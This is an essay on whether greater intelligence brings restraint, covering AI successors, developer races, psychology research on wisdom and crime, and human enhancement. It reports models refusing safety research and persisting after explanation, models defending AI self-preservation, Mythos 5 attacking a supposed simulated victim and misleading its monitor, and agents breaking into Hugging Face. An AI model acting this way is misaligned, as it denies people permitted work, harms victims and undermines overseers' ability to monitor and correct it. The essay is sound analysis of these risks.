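Developers could try to make a refusal persist across generations of AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses AI systems that would help build a successor only if it had the same guarantees they did, including the guarantee that it would demand the same of its own successor. But reliably steering even one generation of AI is difficult, and a lasting guarantee would also make the systems harder to correct if their goals turned out to be wrong.

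### The plateau that has not come

Salib predicted that once AIs reached roughly human level, progress would plateau for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". In 2026, progress is speeding up, and AIs are doing a growing share of the work. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code at Anthropic in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did with no more than general direction from people rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Chan and colleagues don't think this has set off an intelligence explosion yet, but say that newer systems are probably getting close.

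Salib seems to have been right about the order in which AIs would acquire the relevant abilities. In 2024, GPT-4 could explain why a more capable AI might be dangerous to an existing one, but it wasn't very good at machine learning research. Models have since become good at that research, and nobody has solved alignment. According to Salib, AIs that acquire the abilities in this order should wait to build more capable ones.

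A defender can reply that the prediction is untested because it applies only under certain conditions. Salib was writing about AIs that pursue their own goals and have some say over whether to improve, and excluded tools that people use to improve AI. Salib also warned that people could waste the opportunity by pushing AI past human level themselves. People are doing that, and models work on what their companies assign. It also isn't clear that AI has reached human level in Salib's sense, which covers all cognitive tasks. In an October 2026 poll by Cybernews, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of 103 AI researchers said that artificial general intelligence already exists.

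So the prediction hasn't strictly failed, but the conditions make it much less comforting. If AIs will pause only once they have a say, people must first give up or lose some control over AI research. And if progress does slow, the cause may be unrelated to AIs' reluctance. Chan and colleagues list other obstacles, such as limited computing power and the tendency of each new discovery to take more effort than the last.

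Part of this argument can already be tested. If it is right, models that understand the risk should show some reluctance to build their successors, even if nobody lets them refuse. They appear to understand the risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, and the typical answer was 10%. Yet models mostly help build their successors without apparent reluctance.

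In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a small test of this that he tried as an ordinary user. An AI trained a small language model from scratch after a single request, and when he asked for improvements, it tried many kinds. But the small model was far weaker than the AI that made it, so it posed no threat to that AI.

Today's models may have no stable goals that a successor could threaten, or they may have such goals but not think about them while working. Similarly, Mythos 5 carried on with its attack during the task, although it recognized the harm when researchers asked.

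### What models have refused to do

Some models have refused to work on other models, though mostly not for the reason Salib gives. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at AISI tested Anthropic's Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, along with OpenAI's GPT-5. In simulated scenarios, each model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had to help change, improve or monitor a model. They report that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused safety research, while Opus 4.1 refused much less often and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

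The researchers varied whether the model under study was the assistant itself or a different model. If the assistant refused out of fear of being replaced, it should have refused less often when the research was on a different model, but overall it didn't. The purpose of the research mattered far more. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were much more likely to refuse work meant to make models less inclined to preserve themselves or to report wrongdoing than work meant to make them better at mathematics. They often objected that a model's self-preservation was sometimes legitimate.

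Some refusals did concern the assistant's own training. The stated reasons were that an AI shouldn't help train itself and that people should approve and oversee such work. This looks more like respect for human oversight than protection of the models' own goals, although an AI that wanted to protect its goals might give the same reasons.

The refusals were also fairly fragile. When Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 worked on their own and received repeated reminders to finish, both occasionally gave in after a few rounds. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with one of AISI's projects until a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, while Opus 4.5 refused even after that explanation.

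Souly and colleagues found no confirmed case in which any of the four models they tested secretly sabotaged the research. That is reassuring about those models, but a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would notice. All four are also more than a year old and far less capable than today's best models.

A model can also be less helpful in building its successors because its developer has restricted it. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes measures that limit how well Claude helps with requests aimed at developing leading language models. One reason Anthropic gave is that recent models can speed up their own development. The restriction reflects Anthropic's judgement and commercial interests, so it isn't evidence of the models' own goals.

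### Why people who see the danger may still build

People building AI often say that it could be catastrophic. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control, but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. Governments feel the same pressure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

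Whether this reasoning makes sense depends on how large the danger is. Conitzer analyses a game in which two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it, and each start causes expected damage of r to both players. If neither starts, both get 0.

| Expected damage | What each player does | Result for each player |
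|---|---|---|
| r = 1/4 | Starts, whatever the other does | 1/2 |
| r = 3/4 | Starts, whatever the other does | −1/2 |
| r = 3/2 | Doesn't start, whatever the other does | 0 |
| r = 3/2, but a second start adds no damage | Does whatever the other does | 0 if neither starts, −1/2 if both do |

With a damage of 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Salib and Goldstein describe between humans and AI. A player that starts gains 1, but does 3/4 damage to itself and another 3/4 to the other player. Each player therefore gains by starting, but if both start, both end up worse off than if neither had. This can happen even when both players understand the game perfectly.

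The last row may be the most realistic, because if AI is going to kill everyone, it makes little difference how many companies build it. A player whose rival has already started suffers the full damage anyway, and gets −1/2 by joining in but −3/2 by holding back. Both players would be content to hold back if each trusted the other to do the same. Conitzer suggests that they might reach the bad outcome by habit, because companies that have always pushed ahead with weaker and safer systems expect each other to keep doing so even once the stakes have changed.

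Insight is enough to stop a developer in only one of these cases, the one where building does that developer more harm than good whatever the others do. In that case, developers who underestimated r might stop if they were clever enough to see their mistake. In the other dangerous cases, they would also need an agreement that each could trust the others to keep.

### Cutting corners to win

Companies choose how carefully to build AI as well as whether to build it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how much care teams take when they compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. The chance that the winner's AI is safe equals its level of precautions.

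If the AI is unsafe, every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much a team minds losing. A team with an e of 0 is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and e is 1. If the leader sets its precautions at 0.5, its rival can win by choosing slightly less than 0.4. That gives the rival almost a 40% chance of a safe victory, when it would otherwise get nothing. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its precautions too, and this continues until the leader is down to 0.1 and the rival has none left to cut. The leader then wins, with a 90% chance of disaster.

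In this two-team case, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's precautions with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% |

The teams in the model make no mistakes. If both became more skilled by the same amount, the lead would still be 0.1 and the danger would be just as great. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger tends to rise when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team can then tell exactly how much caution it has to give up to win. The danger falls if the leader is further ahead or the teams mind losing less. The model is very simple, and it leaves out one reason for caution, which is that real companies lose customers and face lawsuits when their products do harm.

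### When only one developer has to be wrong

A group can also build something dangerous without a race, because its members judge the danger independently. Suppose ten developers could each build an AI that would cause a disaster, and each will hold back if it realizes this. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the AI safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one builds it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

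Better judgement helps, but less than one might expect. With ten developers, halving each one's chance of error to 5% still leaves a 40% chance that somebody builds the AI. Lowering that to 10% would require each developer's chance of error to be about 1%. If better technology allowed a hundred developers to build the AI, the same 1% chance of error would give a 63% chance that somebody does.

Changing how the group decides helps much more. If at least six of the ten developers had to agree before anyone could go ahead, the chance of a mistaken decision would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000, though each developer would be no wiser. These figures assume the developers make mistakes independently. Real developers read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together. If they always agreed, the risk would be 10% under either rule.

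### What AI researchers believe about the risk

The best-known estimates come from a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports their answers to a question about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Among the 1,321 who answered, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority gave much higher figures than the rest. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the results of a 2024 survey as "coming soon". The November 2026 study of language models still used the 2023 figures for comparison.

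The survey may overstate researchers' concern. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the survey went to about 20,000 researchers, so about 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined and objected that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who expect doom.

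The Cybernews poll from October 2026 is more recent but much smaller, and it didn't ask about extinction. Playtech reports that 30.4% of the researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible.

Some people who have worked at the leading companies give higher estimates. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%, without giving a timeframe, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was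 no regulation or coordinated slowdown. People who are very worried are more likely to announce a number, so these figures may not be typical of their colleagues.

### Too little intelligence or the wrong incentives

Many of the people closest to the technology don't deny the danger, which suggests that ignorance isn't the main reason people keep building it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* reports Coxon's view that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the stakes well but "are locked in a race to get there first". If Coxon is right, understanding the danger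 hasn't been enough to take Anthropic out of the race.

Someone who thinks another company will build the technology anyway can reasonably keep working on it. Suppose a company believes that the risk of disaster is 5% if it builds the technology first and 10% if a rival does. By its own estimate, it makes the world safer by trying to win. But its rivals may believe the same about themselves, and they can't all be the most careful. Each new competitor also narrows the leader's lead, which in the race model leaves less room for precautions.

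By Sternberg's standard of adaptive intelligence, an industry that did this to itself would be unintelligent however clever its members were. That is a fair description of the group, but it doesn't show what any one member should do differently. A company that stops alone protects nobody if its rivals carry on, though it may make an agreement easier to reach by showing that it is serious. Some companies have moved toward slowing down. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development of leading models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek reports that later, in the week of Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was open to slowing down, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown.

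The people who see the danger most clearly are the most likely to leave AI companies or never join them. A resignation may warn the public, but it leaves the company's decisions to people who are, on average, less worried.

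## Capacities that restrain harm, and how far they go with intelligence in people

AI companies show that understanding a danger doesn't always stop people from creating it. When people say that someone clever "should know better", they often have other capacities in mind, such as wisdom, rational thinking, self-control and concern for others. A superintelligence would have plenty of each if they always came with intelligence. But psychologists have measured all of them in people, and most correlate with intelligence weakly or not at all.

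### Wisdom

Sternberg's tests of adaptive intelligence use much the same criteria as the balance theory of wisdom he published in 1998. *Balance Theory of Wisdom* defines wisdom as using one's intelligence, creativity, common sense and knowledge, guided by positive ethical values, to achieve a common good. A wise person balances their own interests against those of other people and the wider community, over the short and long term. They also have to decide whether to adapt to their surroundings, change them or find new ones.

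Suppose a factory manager discovers a solvent leaking into a river. The manager wants a bonus, the workers want to keep their jobs, and the town downstream wants clean water. The manager could live with the leak, repair the plant or move production elsewhere. The manager can balance these interests without giving them equal weight, and Sternberg admits that the common good has no agreed definition.

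Sternberg thinks people can use practical intelligence, unlike wisdom, for bad or selfish ends, according to Evidence-Based Wisdom's *The Balance Theory of Wisdom* (2015). He believes leaders and citizens fail more often from foolishness than from a lack of analytical ability. Foolish people think that they know everything, that they can do anything and get away with it, or that ethics is for others.

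In July 2019, wisdom researchers met in Toronto to settle some of their disagreements. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate, Ardelt and colleagues, 2020), which presents the result, treats wisdom as morally grounded metacognition. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, which includes noticing what one doesn't know and looking at a problem from other people's points of view. The moral part includes pursuing the truth and balancing one's own interests with those of others, though the researchers still differed slightly over what else it involves.

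*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. A cardiologist with a higher IQ might trust their own judgement and miss something important. Conversely, a farmer who is very bad at number puzzles may be the person the village asks to settle its quarrels.

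Psychologists measure wisdom in two ways. In performance tests, people think through a difficult situation, such as a 15-year-old girl wanting to get married immediately, and raters score their answers. In the Berlin test, the raters look for knowledge of life, attention to context, tolerance of other people's values and ability to deal with uncertainty. Questionnaires instead ask people to describe themselves, which is a problem because people who lack wisdom may sincerely believe they are wise. Grossmann (2024) adds in *Wisdom* that a person's wisdom varies from one situation to another, which most questionnaires don't account for.

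### Rational thinking, self-control and concern for others

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that IQ tests miss much of what makes thinking rational. A rational person holds beliefs that fit the evidence and acts in ways that serve their goals. Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for a failure to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. An engineer who is good at solving puzzles might put all their savings into one company on a friend's tip, without asking what could go wrong, while a shopkeeper with an average IQ might keep a record of bad guesses and learn from them.

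Self-control is the ability to resist an impulse for the sake of something that matters more. Intelligent people don't always have more of it than others. A gifted mathematician, for example, may know the exact odds at roulette and still gamble away the rent.

Concern for others means caring about what happens to them for their own sake. A con artist may understand a lonely widow's feelings well and use them to take her money, while a child who can't yet count to ten may give a crying friend a favourite toy.

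Rational thinking prevents harm done by mistake, and self-control prevents harm done on impulse, but both would help someone carry out a patient plan to hurt people. The planner that behaved impeccably until it controlled a town's waterworks had excellent self-control but lacked concern for others.

### How closely they go with intelligence

The table shows how these capacities correlate with intelligence in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises. The wisdom figures come from *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2022), and the others come from *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022), which covers 162,636 people.

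| Trait | Evidence | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom, from performance tests | 17 samples for both kinds of measure | 0.15 |
| Wisdom, from questionnaires | As above | 0.03, not reliably different from 0 |
| Agreeableness (being kind and cooperative) | 109,984 people | 0.00 |
| Altruism | 28,635 people | −0.07 |
| Compassion | 3,044 people | 0.10 |
| Honesty and humility | 32,165 people | 0.02 |
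| Conscientiousness | 120,885 people | −0.02 |
| Self-discipline | 34,262 people | −0.04 |

Even the largest of these correlations is small. With a correlation of 0.15, someone of above-average intelligence has about a 55% chance of being above average in wisdom, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The figure for compassion comes from one questionnaire, and a different one gave a correlation of 0.01.

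The personality figures rely on self-reports, and intelligent people may be better at seeing their own faults or at hiding them. Still, if intelligence made people much kinder, some sign of it should appear among 100,000 people. The personality data give little support to the expectation of participants in one of Myers and Everett's studies, who thought a pill that raised Tom's intelligence would also make him considerably more concerned about morality.

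The two kinds of wisdom measure also correlate with different traits. People who describe themselves as wise also tend to describe themselves as agreeable (a correlation of 0.28), but they are no more intelligent than others. People who perform well on wisdom tests are slightly more intelligent but not reliably more agreeable (0.04). Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, likewise found almost no correlation (−0.01) between performance on the Berlin test and empathy. So the ability to give wise answers seems to be separate from caring about people. This matters for AI because a language model's wisdom is easiest to judge from its answers.

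Intelligence doesn't seem to make people nastier either. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection*, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) combined 48 samples to study narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness). They found no consistent relationship between these traits and general mental ability. This counts against both the idea of the evil genius and the idea that people manipulate others to make up for low intelligence.

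Terrie Moffitt and colleagues (2011), in *A Gradient of Childhood Self-Control Predicts Health, Wealth, and Public Safety*, followed about 1,000 children to the age of 32. Those with less self-control were more likely to have criminal convictions as adults, even after allowing for intelligence and social class.

Intelligence helps with some parts of rational thinking, but apparently not with recognizing one's own biases. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich asked people how prone they and others were to well-known errors of reasoning. Most thought others were more prone to them. This blind spot was no smaller among people with higher cognitive ability, and if anything it was larger. People without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors.

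### Violent crime

The best evidence that intelligence goes with restraint comes from crime statistics. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) studied 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. Almost all Swedish men took an intelligence test at about 18, when the army called them up. Scores ran from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The researchers then checked which men had been convicted of a violent crime, such as assault, robbery or homicide, by the end of 2009.

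Men with higher scores had fewer convictions across the whole range of ability. Among the brothers in the study, those with a violent conviction had an average score of 3.8, compared with 5.2 for the rest. The statistical model has a coefficient of −0.19 per point on the test. Under this model, if a man with an average score has a 6% chance of a violent conviction, a man who scores two points higher has about a 2.6% chance.

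Family background could explain this if some homes both lowered children's test scores and made the children more violent. Adjusting for income, single motherhood and town size hardly changed the coefficient. But these measures miss much about a home, so Frisell and colleagues also compared brothers.

| Comparison | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| All full brothers, treated as unrelated men | −0.19 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.16 |
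| Half-brothers raised together | −0.13 |
| Full brothers raised together | −0.10 |

The more two brothers shared, the less their difference in intelligence mattered. With the coefficient for full brothers, the same two-point advantage would lower a 6% chance to about 4%, rather than 2.6%. Errors in the test scores would shrink the coefficient in any comparison between brothers, but for full brothers probably only to between −0.14 and −0.17. Something that brothers share, perhaps the way their parents treated them, therefore seems to explain part of the link, though Frisell and colleagues conclude that most of the link is not due to childhood environment.

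This still doesn't prove that intelligence makes men less violent. Impulsiveness runs in families about as strongly as intelligence does, so comparing brothers can't separate their effects. A troubled boy may also score lower on the test because he skips school. And the study counts convictions rather than violent acts. The researchers point out that less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify and may do worse under questioning.

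The study also leaves out fraud and other crimes where cleverness helps, so some of the brighter men may have harmed people in ways it didn't count. Others may have had little need for restraint, since a man with a good salary gains little from robbing a shop.

### Cooperation in repeated games

Experiments can better isolate the effect of intelligence on conduct. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, sorted people into groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. Members of each group then played games in which they could profit from cooperating over many rounds. In the long run, the more intelligent groups cooperated much more. Agreeableness and conscientiousness also affected cooperation, but only temporarily.

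Intelligence had a strong effect when players had to weigh a quick gain against a later loss. For example, two players might each get 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. A player who cheats a cooperative partner would get 5 points once, but the partner would never cooperate again.

| Chance of another round each time | Average total from cooperating | Average total from cheating |
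|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12 | 8 |
| 25% | 4 | 5.3 |

When the game is likely to continue, cheating is a mistake, and a more intelligent player is more likely to see this. Intelligence also helps a player who cares only about points see that cheating is better when the game will probably end soon. This also helps explain why reasoning made language models less generous in Li and Shirado's shared-pool game, which had only one round, so the models had nothing to lose later. Both results fit the view that intelligence helps agents find what benefits them, which is sometimes cooperation.

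A follow-up experiment suggests that cooperation also depends on who the partner is. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in partners who were less intelligent. In another game, where players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best, at least when the payoffs weren't very unequal. The gap between a superintelligence and a human would be far larger than any gap between these players. If the pattern held across that larger gap, the AI might cooperate well with other AIs and badly with people.

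### Moral values and moral experts

More intelligent people may also hold moral values less strongly. Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, studied 1,320 people in two samples. According to GOOD's *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less*, participants took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning and answered a questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. In both samples, people who scored higher on the tests endorsed all six values less strongly.

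Clever people also put less weight on care, which is more surprising than their questioning authority and purity. The finding may reflect how people answer questionnaires more than how they treat each other. Some people agree readily with almost any statement, and if they also tend to score lower on cognitive tests, all six values would look weaker among the most able. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* notes that the study can't establish causation and that tests of behaviour would help.

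*Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a much larger study, of more than 15,000 Australian adults, that points the other way. People with higher intelligence were more likely to value benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature), and less likely to value security, tradition and conformity. The two studies may not conflict, because someone can feel less strongly about every moral value and still rank kindness above tradition. Neither study measured how people behaved.

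Studying ethics professors is a better test of whether skill at moral reasoning improves conduct. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed 198 of them, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some of the answers against records of what the professors had done.

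The ethicists held stricter views on some of these matters but did not behave clearly better on any of them. For example, 60% of the ethicists thought it was bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the non-philosophers, a difference that could be due to chance.

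In 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a replication of the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again, the ethicists behaved no better on most matters, though they did report eating less meat. The studies don't prove that moral reasoning has no effect, since the ethicists might have behaved worse had they chosen another career. The professors are also ordinary, mostly decent people, very unlike the amoralist who steals without reluctance. But years of professional thought about ethics seem to have changed their stated views more than their behavior.

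### Why a link in people may not carry over to machines

Even a strong link between intelligence and good conduct in people might depend on things that a machine lacks. Nearly everyone has social emotions that evolved in small groups and lives under laws that punish violence. Johnson and colleagues point out that shame, guilt, punishment and a bad reputation all discourage betrayal. Intelligence may reduce crime largely by helping people foresee these consequences.

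Suppose a robbery would bring in $1,000, prison would be as bad as losing $20,000, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected loss from prison is then $2,000, more than the robbery would bring in, so it isn't worth it. Someone who wrongly puts the chance at 3% expects to lose only $600 and goes ahead, while a more intelligent person estimates the risk correctly and doesn't. Now suppose the robber is an AI that can't be imprisoned and feels no guilt. Estimating the risk correctly would then lead it to commit the robbery, because it has nothing to lose.

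People who feel little guilt offer a hint of what happens when it is missing. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies suggesting that among people with psychopathic personalities, higher intelligence may go with *more* violence. That evidence is limited, but the pattern is what we would expect if intelligence mainly made people better at acting on the motives they already had.

Cognitive ability may not predict prosocial traits in the same way for everyone. *What Childhood Leaves Behind*, which uses data on 24,140 people in the United Kingdom, proposes that the link between cognitive ability and trust in other people depends partly on how disadvantaged someone was as a child. If upbringing can alter such a link within one country, it would be rash to assume that the link holds for AI, which has no childhood.

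Human data also cover a narrow range of ability. The Swedish test had nine levels, and a superintelligence would be far beyond the ninth. Studies of people can't show whether restraint would keep increasing with intelligence beyond that range, level off, or decrease once an agent was clever enough never to get caught.

Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up something like human conscience along with human knowledge. If so, the evidence from people would be more relevant to them than to an AI trained in some other way. But that evidence suggests only a weak link between intelligence and the capacities that restrain harm, and further training could break it, as the experiments with insecure code showed.

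### Building wisdom into AI

If wisdom doesn't come automatically with intelligence, developers could try to build it in. Johnson and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, propose doing this by improving machines' metacognition. They think people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve, for example because the values at stake can't be put on one scale or because nobody can list everything that might happen. People approach these problems with rules of thumb and stories about what might go wrong. They use metacognition to gather the information these strategies need, choose between the strategies when they conflict, and check whether the result makes sense.

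The proposal includes several ways to give an AI this ability:

- Developers could first train a model to recognize when a situation calls for humility, then train it to act humbly.
- A system could stop whenever its confidence fell below a set level, and then reconsider or ask for help.
- A separate "auditor" could look for flaws in the system's reasoning.
- Several independent AIs could have to agree before any of them did something important.

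Johnson and colleagues expect a wise AI to be more reliable in unfamiliar situations, better at explaining itself and easier to cooperate with. They also see wisdom as a way to align AI even though people disagree about values and may change their minds later. Developers could give an AI good strategies for reasoning instead of trying to give it the "right" values. One such strategy is a bias toward inaction, where the AI doesn't act if the action risks harm by any of several conflicting moral standards.

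For example, an AI that runs a waterworks might receive an order to cut off a family that hasn't paid its bill. The law may allow this, but many people think it's wrong to leave children without water, so the AI would hold off and ask someone. The strategy needs judgement, because doing nothing can also cause harm. An AI that stopped adding chlorine whenever anyone objected could make a whole town ill.

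Better metacognition might have helped in the July 2026 incident, when Mythos 5 used bad arguments to convince itself that its victim was simulated. An auditor that rejected those arguments could have stopped the attack or alerted someone. But the auditor would have to be hard to fool, because in another incident Mythos 5's reasoning misled the AI monitor checking it.

The main objection is that skill in wise reasoning may serve any goal. If the planner that intends to poison the waterworks were good at metacognition, it would notice that it didn't know how often inspectors tested the water, and find out. It would imagine the plan failing and look for the cause. It might ask a copy of itself to criticize the plan, and wait another year if its confidence was too low. All of this would make the poisoning more likely to succeed. A bias toward inaction would stop the planner, but only because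 it includes a rule against harming people, which is a value and not just a way of reasoning.

The Toronto researchers understood wisdom to include moral aims, which would mean that a poisoner can't be wise. Developers would still have to find a way to give an AI those aims, as they would if intelligence were defined to include the common good. Improving the AI's metacognition would be enough only if good metacognition tends to produce such aims. Johnson and colleagues offer some evidence that it might, because people with wise metacognition are more oriented toward the common good. But those people had human emotions and upbringings, and the results for agreeableness and empathy suggest that the link may depend on how researchers measure wisdom. Johnson and colleagues list as an open question whether someone could use wise AI for malicious ends. They argue that trying to build wise AI is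 still better than making AI more capable without wisdom, though not necessarily safer than stopping AI progress altogether.

Metacognition would be most useful in an AI that already cared somewhat about people. Such an AI could still do harm by being overconfident or failing to consider who might get hurt, and wiser reasoning would correct both mistakes.

It would be hard to tell this AI from one that only reasoned wisely. Johnson and colleagues suggest adapting the tests of wise reasoning psychologists give people, and adding dilemmas an AI agent might face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. But a model can give a wise answer about a dilemma and then act differently during a long task. A more revealing experiment would train one copy of a model only in metacognition, leave another unchanged, and put both in situations where harming someone would help the model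 reach its goal. If the trained copy did less harm even when it was sure of its facts and sure to get away with it, the objection would be much weaker.

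## Whether cognitive enhancement would make people more careful

If wisdom is hard to build into machines, another option is to improve the people who build them. Cognitive enhancement means raising human cognitive ability by biological or technical means, such as selecting embryos by their genes or implanting devices in the brain. Some of the people most worried about AI want much more cognitive enhancement. Others think cleverer people would mainly find new ways to cause a disaster.

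### Stopping AI, then enhancing researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares describe one plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page from the online supplement to their 2025 book. The world would first stop developing the most advanced AI. It would then make many researchers considerably more intelligent and give them years or decades to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve alignment in principle, but that nobody today is good enough at it for confidence in a solution to mean much. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who thought they were learning to turn lead into gold. Unlike an alchemist's mistake, a mistake with superintelligence might kill everyone, so researchers can't learn by trial and error. Einstein worked out general relativity without much trial and error, from slight evidence, before anyone could compare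 clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were rationalizing, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

Many AI researchers would rather have AI solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to do this would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its proposals were safe. They argue that enhanced humans would start with human motives, because they would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else. These humans also wouldn't have to become superintelligent, only intelligent enough to design a safe superintelligence.

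Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a group assigned to create superintelligence might serve its own interests or try to seize power. They think this is manageable if the members are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution. They are also unsure whether enhancement on this scale will be feasible. They say the plan can't run alongside AI development, because even enhanced researchers would probably lose a race against companies that didn't wait for alignment.

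The plan relies on enhancement leaving people's motives much as they were, rather than making them good. This is plausible, since kindness hardly varies with intelligence. The plan also assumes that much more intelligent people would see their own errors, which is more doubtful. Within the range psychologists have studied, people with higher cognitive ability were no better at recognizing their own biases. That might change at levels of intelligence beyond Einstein's, but nobody has data on such people.

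### The reversal test

The blogger tsvibt, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, an essay from November 2025, makes a broader case. HIA is human intelligence amplification, another name for cognitive enhancement, and X-risk is existential risk, which here means the risk that AI wipes out humanity. The shortest argument has three steps:

1. Making people less intelligent wouldn't lower the risk.
2. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence happened to be the safest.
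3. So making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk.

This is a version of a test that the philosophers Bostrom and Ord devised in *The Reversal Test* (2006) to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In one study of this bias, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with a reliable supply preferred to keep it, and under 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable supply that another group had. In that other group, 58% preferred to keep their own supply and under 6% wanted the reliable one.

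Suppose someone thinks that raising average intelligence would be bad overall. Bostrom and Ord would ask whether lowering it would also be bad. Anyone who says yes is claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few levels can have that property, so it is up to that person to explain why this one does. Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations and reject them all in the case of intelligence:

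- **Evolution may have found the best level.** But modern life requires different skills, and evolution favours having descendants, not living well.
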